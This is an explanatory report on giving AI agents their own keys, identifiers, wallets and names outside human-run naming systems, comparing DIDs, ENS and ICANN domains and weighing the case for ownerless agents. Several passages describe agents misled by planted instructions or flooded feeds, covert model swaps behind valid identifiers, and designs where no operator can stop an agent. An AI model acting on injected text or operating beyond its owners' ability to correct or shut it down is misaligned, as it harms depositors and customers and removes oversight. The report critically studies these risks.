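# Persistent identities and addresses for AI agents outside human-run naming systems: the aims and the risks

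## What does it mean for an AI agent to have its own identity and address?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and act through digital tools over many steps, without a person approving each one. To interact with anyone outside its own computer, it needs a label that others can recognise and an address where it can receive messages. It usually relies on people for both, for example by using a company's web address or a chat account that an employee opened. Some engineers now propose giving agents their own labels and addresses, based on cryptographic keys and public registers instead of someone else's account or domain name.

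Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, followed one working agent through the kind of changes that make people want agents to have a persistent identity. The agent started on a laptop, reasoning through OpenAI's coding tool Codex and talking to its user on Slack. It moved to a desktop computer and back. Then Anthropic's Claude Code replaced Codex, which also changed the model, and finally the conversation moved from Slack to Telegram. The agent's identity record, private memory, program code and the numbers of 22 past tasks stayed intact. It had no unfinished work at the time, which made the moves easier.

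The agent's user always knew where it had moved. But if the same agent sold translations to strangers, a customer who had bought from it on the laptop would have to find it on the desktop, check that it was the same program they had dealt with before, and pay it by a method that still worked after the move.

### Keys, registers and addresses

Recognition works through a key pair. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) is the US government's specification for the method. A computer generates two mathematically related keys: a secret key, which the holder keeps, and a public key, which the holder publishes. To sign a message, software usually condenses it into a short digest and combines the digest with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. The check fails if even one word of the message has changed, and nobody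 without the secret key can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

The customer keeps the agent's public key from the first sale. When a program on the desktop answers to the agent's label, the customer sends it a random number to sign. If the signature is valid for the saved public key, the program can use the matching secret key. The number must be new each time, because an eavesdropper could otherwise replay an old signature.

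Finding the agent is an older problem. Saltzer (1993), in *On the Naming and Binding of Network Destinations*, first published in 1982, started from the rule that a name identifies what you want and an address identifies where it is. A service may need to move between machines "without losing its identity as a service", and a network can allow this if it keeps a table linking the service to its machine and changes only that entry when the service moves. Saltzer gave an example from the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, where the label RADC-Multics looked like the name of a computing service at the Rome Air Development Center but actually named the network port the machine was plugged into. Anyone who moved the machine to another port had to teach its users a new label or change the tables in all the other computers.

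Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, finds the same mistake in current agent software. A company identifies its invoice-approving agent by web address. When the company changes cloud provider, the address changes and every workflow that referred to the agent breaks.

Saltzer used "name" for every sort of label, but for agents it helps to distinguish identifiers from names. An identifier is a unique label, often a long string that software computes from the public key. A name is a label that people can read and remember. The address is where messages currently reach the agent, and only the address should change when the agent moves.

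A register lists each identifier with its public key and current address. One operator or a blockchain may keep it. After the move to the desktop, the agent signs a short notice giving its new address. If the signature matches the key on file, the new address replaces the old one, and customers can find it by looking up the identifier they already have. To receive payment, the agent needs a wallet, which is a key pair that controls funds on a blockchain. Customers send money to an account label derived from the public key, and only the secret key can be used to move the money on. People call that label a wallet "address", but here it counts as an identifier because it stays valid wherever the agent runs.

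### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves very little beyond the fact that whoever produced it could use the secret key. As NIST points out, anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States, and the signature will still be valid. Somebody has to vouch for the link between the key and its holder, for instance by issuing a certificate after checking who the holder is.

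For a human signer, that link gives a customer most of what they want to know. It doesn't for an agent, because the model behind the key can change. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who registers a valid identifier, lets the agent earn a good reputation and then secretly puts a different model behind it, while every signature still passes. Even an honest operator may be unable to show which model is running. After the switch to Claude Code, Zhao and Zhao collected twelve responses labelled with the name of an Anthropic model, but the client software supplied the label, and they had no independent confirmation of what ran on the provider's servers.

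Copying an agent also complicates its identity. If its secret key is stored in an ordinary file, someone can copy the agent's whole directory, including the key, to a second server. Two programs then share one identifier, and a customer who checks signatures can't tell them apart.

A signature also doesn't show who gave the orders. When an agent signs a payment, its owner may have asked for it, or a stranger may have planted the instruction in an email that the agent read. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin identity" for the link from an agent's action to the human behind it, and "thick identity" for whatever distinguishes one agent from another. A key pair alone provides neither, only a label to which someone might later attach them.

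Ramil and colleagues propose adding three checks to the key: a fingerprint of the model, a running record of the agent's behaviour, and a signed delegation from a responsible human. The delegation is the simplest, since it is one more signature. The behavioural record is harder to rely on. As Arbel and colleagues note, two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and a patient fraudster would choose a substitute model that behaves like the original until it is time to commit the fraud.

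### Three degrees of human control

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) observes that whoever holds the key to a standard wallet has unilateral control of it, and calls this a poor fit for autonomous agents. Much therefore depends on who can access the key, and existing designs allow three degrees of access.

**A human holds the key and the agent uses it.** In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, the owner keeps a master secret, writes the spending rules and can freeze any agent. The agent can't sign payments itself, so it sends each request to a separate module, which checks the request against the rules and then signs or declines. This protection fails if a careless installation gives the agent's own process access to the signing functions, because a hijacked agent can then bypass the rules entirely.

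**The agent holds the key but a human can reach it.** In the simplest case, the key is in a file on a server the owner administers. The agent can sign without approval, and the owner can read, replace or delete the file. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a more careful version, in which the funds are in an account that runs its own checking code. The agent gets a limited key, which the owner can revoke at any time, and the code rejects any transaction above the spending cap. Other systems split a key into shares, so that the agent's machine, the owner's phone and a rule-checking service must cooperate on each signature. These systems fall somewhere between this degree and the previous one.

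*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate their keys inside protected hardware and seal them there, so that nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can extract a key or sign on its behalf. The machine's owner can still shut it down, but this only stops the agent and doesn't give anyone control of its identity or money.

### What stays the same when the parts change

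Careful operators replace an agent's keys from time to time in case one has leaked, so something other than the key has to identify the agent as the same one before and after the change.

*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source identity system for humans and long-lived AI agents. It identifies each agent by a permanent record, to which the agent's keys, login sessions, client software and running program are attached. The record remains when operators change any of these, and the system decides case by case whether others should still trust a login from before the change. Nobody may reassign a retired agent's identifier, because old log entries would then point to the wrong agent.

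The arrangement shifts some of the risk from the key to the record. An attacker who attaches their own public key to another agent's entry can sign in with a valid signature without stealing anything, and the system will attribute that signature to the victim. Wang and colleagues treat this misattribution as the central security problem. Their software doesn't yet match the design. The first release passed 61 conformance checks and failed nine, and some of its historical records still pointed to a human-style user number instead of the permanent entry.

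SoulAuth can record that events before and after a move belong to one identity, but it deliberately leaves open whether the memory, model or behaviour is still "the same mind". Zhao and Zhao use a stricter definition, in which the lasting agent consists of an identity record, a memory and a body of program code, each with a traceable history. The model, host and chat channel can be replaced, but wiping the memory without authority breaks continuity, even if the agent keeps the same label. Rodriguez includes the agent's job in its identifier, so an agent that moves to a new cloud provider stays the same, but one that its issuer reclassifies from approving invoices to some other task becomes a new agent with a new identifier.

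All of them need a way to deal with copies, and Zhao and Zhao's is the most fully worked out. Before a move, the old host stops taking work and marks itself as retired. The new host loads the saved state, checks it and takes the next number in a running count. The software then rejects any process with an old number. In one trial, a desktop finished a small calculation that a laptop had begun, and the laptop's copy would not restart. Five round trips to another runtime also succeeded on the first attempt, though the tasks were simple sums and an operator supervised throughout. The method works only with programs that check the count. Slack and Telegram don't, so a stolen copy with working passwords could keep using them. If a move fails and the old host has to resume, a human operator must first confirm that no other copy is active.

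Asking an agent who it is won't settle the matter, because an unauthorised copy may give all the right answers and the rightful successor may behave differently after a change of model. Zhao and Zhao's companion paper, *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), tests how faithfully an agent keeps to its declared identity under different models, and treats that question separately from cryptographic identity.

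Arbel and colleagues raise the harder objection by comparing an agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose sailors replace its planks one by one until none of the originals is left. An agent's weights (the numbers that make up its model), standing instructions and context can also be replaced in turn, and it is unclear at what point it becomes a different agent. For legal purposes, they would identify an agent by its goals, because a penalty deters only if it falls on the thing whose goals led to the harm, but no register records goals. For finding and paying an agent, it seems enough that a register lists it as the same one. That listing is a much weaker basis for trust, because a customer who was happy with the old model has learned rather little about the new one, even though the identifier, reputation and wallet have carried over.

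### Who can refuse, change or cancel the identity?

People remain involved in all of these systems. They own the computers, write the register software and run the machines that keep a blockchain going. Being "outside human-run naming systems" is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on who can refuse an agent an identity, change it or cancel it.

Slack controls the identity of an agent that the world knows as a Slack account. Rodriguez's identifiers survive a change of host, but each public one would normally begin with an organisation's domain name, and that organisation signs the expiring token that lets the agent into the directory. It can decline to sign, or let the token lapse. SoulAuth lets an agent exist without any human's account behind it, but whoever administers the system can suspend the agent. A bare key pair depends least on others. Anyone with a computer can generate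 one, so nobody can refuse it, and the most others can do is stop accepting its signatures.

Whoever controls an agent's key may not control its entry in a register. An agent might have a key sealed in hardware but appear only in a register that one company runs. If the company deletes the entry, the agent can still sign, but new customers can't find it. Or the agent's owner might hold the key while the entry sits on a blockchain whose rules allow no deletion. The owner can then stop the agent from signing but can't remove the entry.

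## Why do some people want agents to hold their own identities?

Some people want agents to hold their own identities so that an agent stays reachable after it changes computers, or keeps its reputation when it joins a new marketplace. Others want an agent to be able to receive money without a bank account, deal safely with agents it has never met, or carry on when a platform closes its account. The most ambitious want agents that people can trust without trusting whoever deployed them.

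These aims don't all require the same thing. Suppose an agent has a lasting key, but its owner keeps a copy and can switch the agent off. If the agent can still do what its backers hoped, the aim is a reason to give agents lasting keys, but not to remove the owner's control.

### Reaching an agent behind a firewall

Teodor (2026) makes the networking case in *Problem Statement*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Most homes and offices put many devices behind one public address, a technique called network address translation. The router lets replies in but usually drops connections that start outside. An agent on a laptop can therefore call a web service, but other agents can't call the laptop. Teodor estimates that 88% of real-world networks use some form of address translation, but gives no source for the figure.

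Two common protocols, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting them to each other, run over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. If two agents are both behind routers that block incoming connections, one of them has to set up a public web server before they can talk. Teodor proposes instead to give each agent a permanent virtual address and keep a register of where it currently is. *Pilot Protocol*, a companion draft, sets out to do this.

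The owner can stay in charge. Teodor's requirements include owner and administrator roles for each private network of agents, and a log of who changed what. Everyone also still has to trust the register's operator, a third party, because anyone who broke into the register could redirect an agent's messages.

### Dealing with strangers' agents

Teodor also complains that existing security tools depend on a person being present. When someone first connects to a remote computer with the login program SSH, they are supposed to check the fingerprint of that computer's key by eye, but an agent working alone has nobody to do that. Teodor wants agents to be invisible by default and unable to contact each other until both have agreed. This relies on the agent's judgement, and planted instructions could lead it to accept a contact it should refuse.

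An agent that agrees to talk may still be dishonest. a16zcrypto, the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says in *Agents are starting to operate real systems* that merchants will keep blocking agents until there is a standard way for an agent to show whom it represents, what it may do and how it gets paid. Although it invests in this technology, a16zcrypto wants an agent's owner to be easier to find, and it proposes a signed credential that links the agent to its "principal", the person or company it acts for.

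*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from an academic cryptocurrency research group, examines what could replace an owner's word as a reason to trust an agent. Under A2A, agents publish descriptions of themselves, but somebody still has to vouch for those descriptions. Protected hardware can show that a particular program ran, but this tells a stranger who isn't allowed to read the program little about whether it is safe. The survey suggests that a second AI model inside the hardware could inspect the private code and publish a score. It leaves open how reliable that model would be against code written to fool it.

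### Keeping a reputation across platforms

ENS, which provides readable names for accounts on the Ethereum blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together), argues for portable reputation. According to ENS's *The Identity Problem in Agentic Commerce* (2026), good agents "reset to zero" whenever they enter a new environment, while bad ones can easily keep coming back. ENS suggests ERC-8004, a proposed standard for blockchain registers of agents, as a way to carry an agent's record between environments. ENS has an interest in this argument because it wants agents to use its names.

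A lasting identifier lets a translation agent show a new marketplace the reviews it earned on the old one. It doesn't stop an agent with terrible reviews from dropping its identifier and starting again, because a new key pair is free. Customers then have reason to distrust every newcomer, and Allen and colleagues note that this can make reputation systems favour incumbents. They add that a bad review comes after the harm and has little effect on an operator nobody can identify.

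A known owner would help with both difficulties, because a customer could look up everything else the owner had run. Removing the owner therefore makes this aim harder to achieve.

### Being paid without a bank account

The best-known version of the payment argument comes from Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *When AI agents start making payments* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet." Banks must verify their customers' identities, and an agent can't pass the check (FinTech Weekly, 2026). Anyone can generate a crypto wallet without an identity check.

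Coinbase sells wallets for agents, but people outside the crypto industry describe the same obstacle. Two speakers at a banking conference said that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). Within one week in October 2026, big US banks decided that outside agents may look at customers' accounts but may not move money on their own, according to the payments news site PYMNTS (2026, *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*).

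Card payments are also impractical for very small purchases, because a processor's minimum fee is about 30 cents and a service may cost a tenth of a cent. Allen and colleagues note that web designers long ago reserved an error code for "Payment Required", but people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can apply a spending rule without getting tired. Some sellers consist only of a server and a price per request, with no website or legal entity, and a16zcrypto points out that a traditional payment company finds these hard to assess.

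The market for agent payments is still small. a16zcrypto counts about $1.6 million a month in agent payments through x402, Coinbase's system for paying inside a web request. That count excludes artificial activity, such as people trading with themselves. Bloomberg had reported $24 million.

The owner can stay involved in all of this, and some of it doesn't require the agent to have a key. Ant International, a payments company, has introduced a business account that agents can use within set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Coinbase's product lets the user cap what an agent spends in a session, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI*, and in November 2026 the company gave customers further controls over their agents' trades. In their survey, Allen and colleagues include among the field's misconceptions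 the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets software pay without asking each time, which ordinary financial systems can also allow, and the operator can still shut down the servers. This point is more persuasive than it would be from a bank, because several of the survey's contributors work for blockchain companies.

People who deploy agents for profit have little reason to give up control of them. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, even when an agent's keys are sealed, the person behind it usually holds a separate set of owner keys, sets the agent's objective and collects the surplus.

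### The case for a separate economy

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, combines these complaints into an argument for doing without human intermediaries. Xu observes that economic institutions assume they are dealing with humans. Banks ask for passports or social security numbers, card networks ask businesses for registration and tax details, and courts rely on being able to fine or imprison somebody. An agent has no identity documents and can't be imprisoned. Setting up a company for it doesn't help much, because the company still needs human directors or beneficiaries.

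Xu argues that blockchains offer three things that these institutions can't:

- **Entry without permission.** An agent generates a key pair and can trade at once, with no sponsor and no official approval.
- **Settlement without trust.** The buyer's agent pays into a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the money. When the seller's agent submits proof that it has done the work, the program checks the proof and releases the payment.
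- **Very small payments.** Software can combine large numbers of payments, each worth a fraction of a cent, and record only the total on the blockchain.

Xu proposes five layers on this foundation. In the bottom layer, agents rent computing power and buy electricity with their own earnings. In the second, they issue their own identifiers and build up a reputation, which they could pledge as security for a loan. The third layer provides models and tools, and the fourth provides payments. In the top layer, agents vote on shared rules in organisations that run on blockchain software. An agent that earned enough could keep itself running indefinitely.

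*The Agent Economy* is a proposal with no experiments, so its case depends on its reasoning. The settlement argument works when a program can check the result, as it can for some calculations. It works much less well for the translation agent, because no cryptographic proof can show that a translation reads well. Xu concedes that there is also no reliable way yet for an agent to prove to a blockchain that it did something in the physical world. The argument from small payments supports automating them, but an owner can authorise that in advance.

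The last claim is that agents which depend on human intermediaries remain "tools rather than participants", but this restates the goal without giving a reason to want it. Elsewhere, Xu gives a practical reason, that people can't supervise millions of agents by hand. That is true, but an owner can set limits and let software enforce them. Xu's own safety proposals do this by restricting what an agent may buy, requiring several approvals for large payments, and allowing emergency pauses. They also include kill-switches for critical infrastructure and, at first, full liability for a human sponsor. People would still be in charge of an agent under all those rules.

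### Surviving a platform's decision

An agent that exists only as an account on someone else's platform can disappear suddenly. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) points out that the company supplying the model can also stop the agent immediately by banning the account or withdrawing the service. ENS adds that if companies own the naming systems, an agent can't take its reputation from one system to another.

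An owner can avoid most of this by keeping the agent's key, listing the agent in an open register, and running a model with freely downloadable weights on rented machines. The owner is often the one who needs the protection, and has no reason to give up control of the agent to get it.

Some proponents go further and want an agent that no operator of any kind can stop. The owner of such an agent must lose both the key and the off switch. The agent must also avoid depending on anyone else who could cut it off, which is difficult. Allen and colleagues consider blockchain payments neutral because the network treats an agent's transaction like a person's. But most agent payments use stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar, and according to the survey, the two main issuers can freeze them and do so when sanctions require it.

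### Trusting the agent instead of its operator

Developers at Nous Research and Teleport/Flashbots, two groups working on AI and blockchains, had a different reason for removing the owner. They wanted to show that an agent's words were its own. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent with an account on the social network X. The developers objected that a human also held the passwords of earlier agents, and could post under an agent's name or delete its posts without followers knowing. They call such an agent "a very sophisticated puppet". A promise to forget the password doesn't help, because people can't forget on purpose and nobody could check if they did.

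TEE_HEE ran inside protected hardware, which changed the passwords of the agent's email and X accounts to ones the developers couldn't see. The hardware then issued a signed certificate that outsiders could compare with the published code.

The developers acknowledged the system's limits. It released the passwords to them after seven days so that they could recover the account, and they could unplug the machine at any time. The language model ran on an outside service, which they simply trusted to pass on its answers faithfully. TEE_HEE demonstrated about a week without human access to the account. This fell short of independence from people, though a promise alone could not have demonstrated as much.

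### What the builders say they want

The best evidence on motives comes from Hu, Liu and Rong, who interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying what they call "self-sovereign" agents, which hold their own secret keys and act without human intervention once launched. Most interviewees were developers and founders at companies providing blockchain or decentralised computing services. The others were two researchers, a manager at a finance firm and the co-founder of an investment company. Hu, Liu and Rong also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on agents and Ethereum, with speakers including Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

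The interviewees disagreed about what a decentralised agent is. One had built an agent that ran entirely in protected hardware, with an email account even its developer couldn't open. Another objected that the models and the logic connecting them usually run elsewhere, so the agent as a whole isn't decentralised.

They agreed more on the motive, which Hu and colleagues summarise as trust. Some thought machines were less likely to cheat than people. One developer said that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said that investors feel safer when the agent holds the keys, because no founder can suddenly sell a large holding and leave everyone else with worthless tokens. Others trusted the hardware and cryptography, or distrusted companies that concentrate power.

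Interviewees and speakers also named more practical benefits. Anyone can check on the blockchain whether an agent voted and paid as the members of a fund had decided, which makes bribery and insider deals harder. An agent can keep applying the policy after people leave the project, and it can sign transactions at any hour. Interviewees and speakers also saw agents as moderators, guides to complicated financial software, and characters in games. Buterin's formula, "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel", gives people a larger role than some interviewees wanted.

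Hu and colleagues identify a central dilemma. The infrastructure removes the need to trust a human, but it protects a language model that makes things up and that outsiders can manipulate. If the agent goes wrong, the features that prevent its operator from interfering also prevent anyone from fixing it. A kill-switch would help, but people would then have to trust whoever holds it. One developer added that it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good. Another interviewee's app already carried agent posts that broke community norms and that nobody could delete.

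The interviewees also said that agents don't fear punishment and that it is unclear who would be legally responsible for them. They added that agents may adjust the stories they tell online to attract investors, so that competition for money crowds out their other purposes. Many of these problems surprised the people who launched the agents.

Some had improvised remedies. In the Spore.fun experiment, agents issue tokens and create successors, and the hardware server stops running any agent whose market value falls for two weeks. Others proposed human "counsellors" who could veto risky actions. Several noted that most current agents would fail anyway if someone cut off their access to data or models.

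The study covered 13 people, many found through one another's referrals and nearly all of them building the technology, so it can help explain why builders want such agents but not how common that wish is among customers. Supporters may also misunderstand what they are trusting. Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous on X in 2024, as managing its own account and wallet, and say its supporters trust it because no human operator can manipulate it. The builders of TEE_HEE, however, used the same chatbot as their example of an agent whose creator holds the account and the key, and whose posts a person copied across by hand.

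### Is the owner the problem?

Proponents can accept that reachability, reputation and payment don't require an ownerless agent and still object to keeping the owner. They argue that everyone else has to trust an owner who can interfere. This is a serious concern for someone who puts savings into a fund that an agent manages, because an owner with the key can empty the fund in a minute, however well the agent invests.

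The reply is much weaker for the translation agent. Its customers risk only the price of one job, and if the work is bad, they would probably rather have an owner to complain to.

Even for the fund, a compromise is possible. One developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues described a system in which several key holders, or a vote of the members, must approve any change to the agent. Another suggested that a group could co-sign upgrades and freeze the agent if necessary. No single person could then take the money, but people could still intervene. The members of the group might collude, though, and a committed proponent would object that depositors now have to trust several people.

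Sealing the agent doesn't end the need for trust either. Depositors must still trust the hardware manufacturer, the author of the code and the supplier of the model. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent may also be able to mislead it. In the Spore.fun experiment, outsiders flooded an agent's social media feed with posts about a token until the agent believed it owned the token. If nobody could open or stop an agent managing a fund, a false belief like that could keep guiding its trades.

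## How does an identity held by an agent differ from a domain name?

The translation agent's owner could make the agent easy to find with existing technology by buying it a domain name such as goodtranslations.com. If the agent moved to another computer, the owner would change the address behind the name without customers noticing. A domain also gives the agent a readable label, unlike a key pair. But somebody has to sign a contract for the domain, and several organisations can take it away.

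### Registering a domain

The domain name system (DNS) is the worldwide directory that turns domain names into network addresses. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates it. Each ending has a registry operator that keeps its master list of names, as Verisign does for .com. The public buys names from other companies, called registrars. Under ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, the standard contract for these companies, a registrar signs up customers, collects their details and submits their domain names to the registry. The customer is called the registrant.

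Registrants accept terms that are strict on paper. Under the amended contract that ICANN (2023) put to a vote, they must give a full name, postal address, email address and phone number, and update these within seven days of any change. Registrants can lose the domain name if they deliberately give false details or ignore a registrar's questions about their details for more than 15 days. Most registrars now hide the details from the public by default but keep them on file.

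A domain registration lasts for a fixed term, often a year. If the registrant doesn't agree to renew by the deadline in a second reminder, the registrar normally cancels the name, and someone else can buy it.

The registrant also agrees in advance to ICANN's procedure for trademark disputes. A trademark owner complains to an approved body, such as the World Intellectual Property Organization, and must show that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the registrant acted in bad faith. A panel can then cancel the name or give it to the trademark owner without a court case.

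Registrars must also act against some kinds of abuse. In April 2024, ICANN told them that a new duty was in force (Weinstein, 2024). A registrar with actionable evidence that somebody is using a name for phishing, malware or a few similar technical attacks must promptly stop or disrupt the abuse. For other crimes, a registrar must investigate reports, and someone with the power to act must review well-founded police reports within 24 hours, but ICANN doesn't prescribe the outcome.

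### Can an agent be the registrant?

Under ICANN's contract, the registrant "must be a person or legal entity other than Registrar". A program is neither, although the contract doesn't mention AI and the drafters were probably thinking of registrars that register names for themselves. The other terms also assume a registrant whom a court can reach. For example, the registrant accepts the jurisdiction of the courts where it is domiciled and agrees to cover the registry operator's losses from any claim over the name. Namefi's *Can an AI Agent Own a Domain?*, from a registrar that sells to users of agents, likewise says that an agent may search for names, register them and renew them, but that the registrant must be a person or an organisation.

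The clause covers only generic endings such as .com and .org. Country endings, including .ai and .io, have their own operators and rules. The clause also does not prevent anyone from entering false details or setting up a shell company.

When a company advertises that agents can buy domains, it usually means that an agent can make the purchase for a human user. Cloudflare (2026) describes one such service, which it designed with the payment company Stripe. The user signs in to Stripe, which vouches for the user's identity, and accepts Cloudflare's terms. The agent can then open a Cloudflare account, pay for a domain and put a website on it. The agent never receives the card number, and by default it can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

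An agent can buy a domain name in seconds. According to Cloudflare's *Register domains wherever you build* (2026), the agent only needs to send the name it has chosen. Cloudflare adds the account's default contact details and charges the default payment method. In the example, a .com costs $8.57 a year. The user becomes the registrant, and Cloudflare won't refund the purchase, so it advises developers to make the agent ask the user before buying.

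*How AI agents can buy their own domain names* describes a service from Purple Flea with less human involvement. Its developer found that agents got stuck on registrars' contact forms and email checks, so he or she replaced these with a single command. The agent pays from a prepaid balance, and no person approves the purchase. ICANN's rules require an ordinary domain to be registered in somebody's name, but the post doesn't explain whose name is used when an agent buys one this way.

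If the seller registers the domain in its own name and lets the agent use it, ICANN's rules make the seller liable for harm from wrongful use of the name, unless it reveals the user's identity and contact details within seven days of receiving reasonable evidence of harm. A seller that had rented a name to an ownerless agent would have no one to identify. Purple Flea's developer also concedes that no human would be there to answer a trademark complaint, and that the name lapses if the agent isn't running when renewal is due.

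Namefi sells a hybrid in which a blockchain token controls a real domain. An agent's wallet can hold and transfer the token, but the domain still has a human or corporate registrant, who still receives any trademark complaints. A registrant normally can't move a domain to another registrar for 60 days after registering it or changing the registrant's details, which leaves some time to contest a theft. The token removes this safeguard because its transfer is generally final once the blockchain confirms it.

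### Making an identifier from a key

In July 2022, W3C, the body that publishes the web's technical standards, adopted a different kind of label, the decentralized identifier or DID (W3C, 2022). A DID's "controller" corresponds to a domain's registrant. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026), a draft of the next version, defines the controller as a "person, organization, or autonomous software" that can change the DID's records. ICANN's contract does not provide for autonomous software as a registrant.

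To set up a DID, the translation agent generates a key pair and derives an identifier from the public key. This might be `did:key:z6Mk` followed by about forty more characters. Here `did` marks the identifier as a DID, and `key` names its method, the rules for creating, looking up and changing identifiers of that type. The rest is unique to this agent.

Next, the agent publishes a DID document, a short file that lists its public key and, if the method allows, the address where it receives messages. A customer's software looks up the identifier and uses the public key in the document to check the agent's signature on a fresh random number.

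A year later, the agent replaces its key as a precaution. It generates a second key pair, writes a new version of the document with the new public key, and authorises the change with the old secret key. The identifier stays the same, so existing customers can still find the agent. But the agent derived that identifier from its first key, so a new customer can't check the second key against it. The customer needs a reliable record of the change, and DID methods differ most in who keeps that record.

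### Methods with and without a register

The did:key method, which the W3C Credentials Community Group specifies, has no record. Software works out the whole document from the public key inside the identifier, so there is nothing to host, renew, edit or delete. *Create a DID:key*, documentation from the identity software company MATTR, warns that the holder can't replace the key. A new key means a new identifier, and everyone who has issued a credential to the old one must reissue it. The method also gives no address for messages.

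EBSI's *DID Method for Natural Persons*, from the European Commission's blockchain project, requires did:key for people but allows it for organisations only if they need neither formal accreditation nor the ability to replace keys. Those limits are serious for an agent that is supposed to last for years, though they hardly matter for a helper program that runs for an hour.

Other methods keep the document on a blockchain or a similar shared ledger. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, built agents that work this way. Anyone can read an agent's document, but only whoever has its secret key can change it, so the agent can replace a key without asking a certificate company. The prototype's "self-controlled" identities still depended on a government, because the Province of British Columbia operates the public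 test ledger it used.

A third group of methods uses a domain. Under did:web, the web address example.com/user/alice becomes did:web:example.com:user:alice, and the document is an ordinary file on that website. Trust Over IP's *Announcing Public Review of the did:webs Method Specification* (2023) says W3C's working group nearly rejected did:web because it depends on centrally registered domains and so inherits their security flaws. Anyone who replaces the file with their own can take over the identity.

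According to the W3C Credentials Community Group, the controller of a did:web identifier only has to remove the file to cancel it. In a related method from Danube Tech, deleting the domain deactivates the DID. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *The did:webvh DID Method* describes a newer version of did:web that adds a history of changes outsiders can verify, so a swapped file is easier to detect. This version still needs a domain to publish the file.

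Sporny and colleagues say that "in an ideal case" no administrator can take a DID away from its controller or block its use. A did:web identifier falls well short of that ideal, because a registrar that suspends the domain also disables the identity. Readers therefore learn very little from the label "decentralized" unless they know which DID method an agent's identifier uses.

### Names that people can read

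Nobody could remember did:key:z6Mk and the forty characters after it. Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, a programmer, explained in *Names* (2001) why this is hard to avoid. A naming system, he argued, can have at most two of three properties, a limit now called Zooko's triangle:

- **Distributed.** No central authority can control the names.
- **Secure.** An attacker can't make a lookup return the wrong result, where some universal policy on who owns each name determines what counts as wrong.
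- **Human-readable.** People can use the names directly.

If software derives a name from a public key, anyone can check that the two belong together without trusting anybody, but the name is a long random-looking string. A readable name has no mathematical link to a key, so somebody must decide who owns it, or anyone can point it at anything. In the DNS, a hierarchy of authorities decides, which makes the names secure and readable but centralised.

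Zooko suggested accepting the limit and using "pet names". A person's own software could keep a private list that shows "my translator" in place of the long string, much as a phone shows a contact's name instead of a number. Pet names work well for agents that a customer already knows, but they can't be advertised on a billboard, because each list is private. Zooko stressed that he had not proved the limit and invited anyone to refute it, provided they first specified the policy that determines who owns a name.

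Blockchains, beginning with Namecoin in 2011, supplied a policy that a name belongs to whoever registers it first, and everyone with a copy of the ledger can check who that was. This comes close to providing all three properties, but it depends on everybody seeing the same ledger. An attacker who can cut a customer off from the rest of the network may be able to show that customer a false one. The policy also guarantees only that a lookup returns whatever the name's holder entered, so if a fraudster registers a bank's name first, the system treats the fraudster as its rightful owner.

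### Who controls an ENS name?

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) applies the same idea to names ending in .eth. A customer pays a program on the Ethereum blockchain to register a name for a number of years, and the program records the customer's wallet as the owner. Purple Flea's example shows a price of $5 for one year, and very short names cost much more. The owner can attach a payment account, a web page or a reference to an entry in an agent register such as ERC-8004. Most browsers can't open .eth names without an extra service, because the ending doesn't exist in the DNS.

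When an ENS name's term ends, the owner has 90 days to renew it. After that, anyone can buy the name and receive any payments that customers still send to it. An agent's owner can guard against this by paying for many years in advance or by asking someone else to renew, since ENS accepts renewal payments from anyone.

People who hold ENS tokens govern ENS by voting, often through delegates, in an organisation called the ENS DAO. They can change prices, set the rules for registering and renewing .eth names, manage other endings within ENS and spend the revenue. They can't delete a .eth name or give it to someone else during its paid term, because the program that records the names has no command for doing so. ENS has also locked that program so that voters can't replace it.

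Owners are less protected at renewal, because the voters could adopt a renewal program that refuses a particular name and then wait for the name to expire. ENS's constitution prohibits this kind of discrimination against owners, but it is a promise that a later vote could amend. An owner who moves a name to a newer version of ENS also depends on whatever powers that version's code gives the voters.

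### A court orders the name disabled

Suppose the translation agent has defrauded hundreds of customers by taking their money and delivering nothing, and a court orders its name disabled.

If the name is goodtranslations.com, the court can send the order to the registrar. The registrar suspends the name, and within a day or two it stops working for almost everyone. The registrar may well have waited for the order, since failing to deliver translations isn't one of the technical abuses that registrars must stop on their own initiative. It has good reason to comply because ICANN can end its contract if a court finds that it disobeyed an order about a domain. If the registrar is abroad and ignores the court, the registry operator can disable the name, and the operator of .com is an American company.

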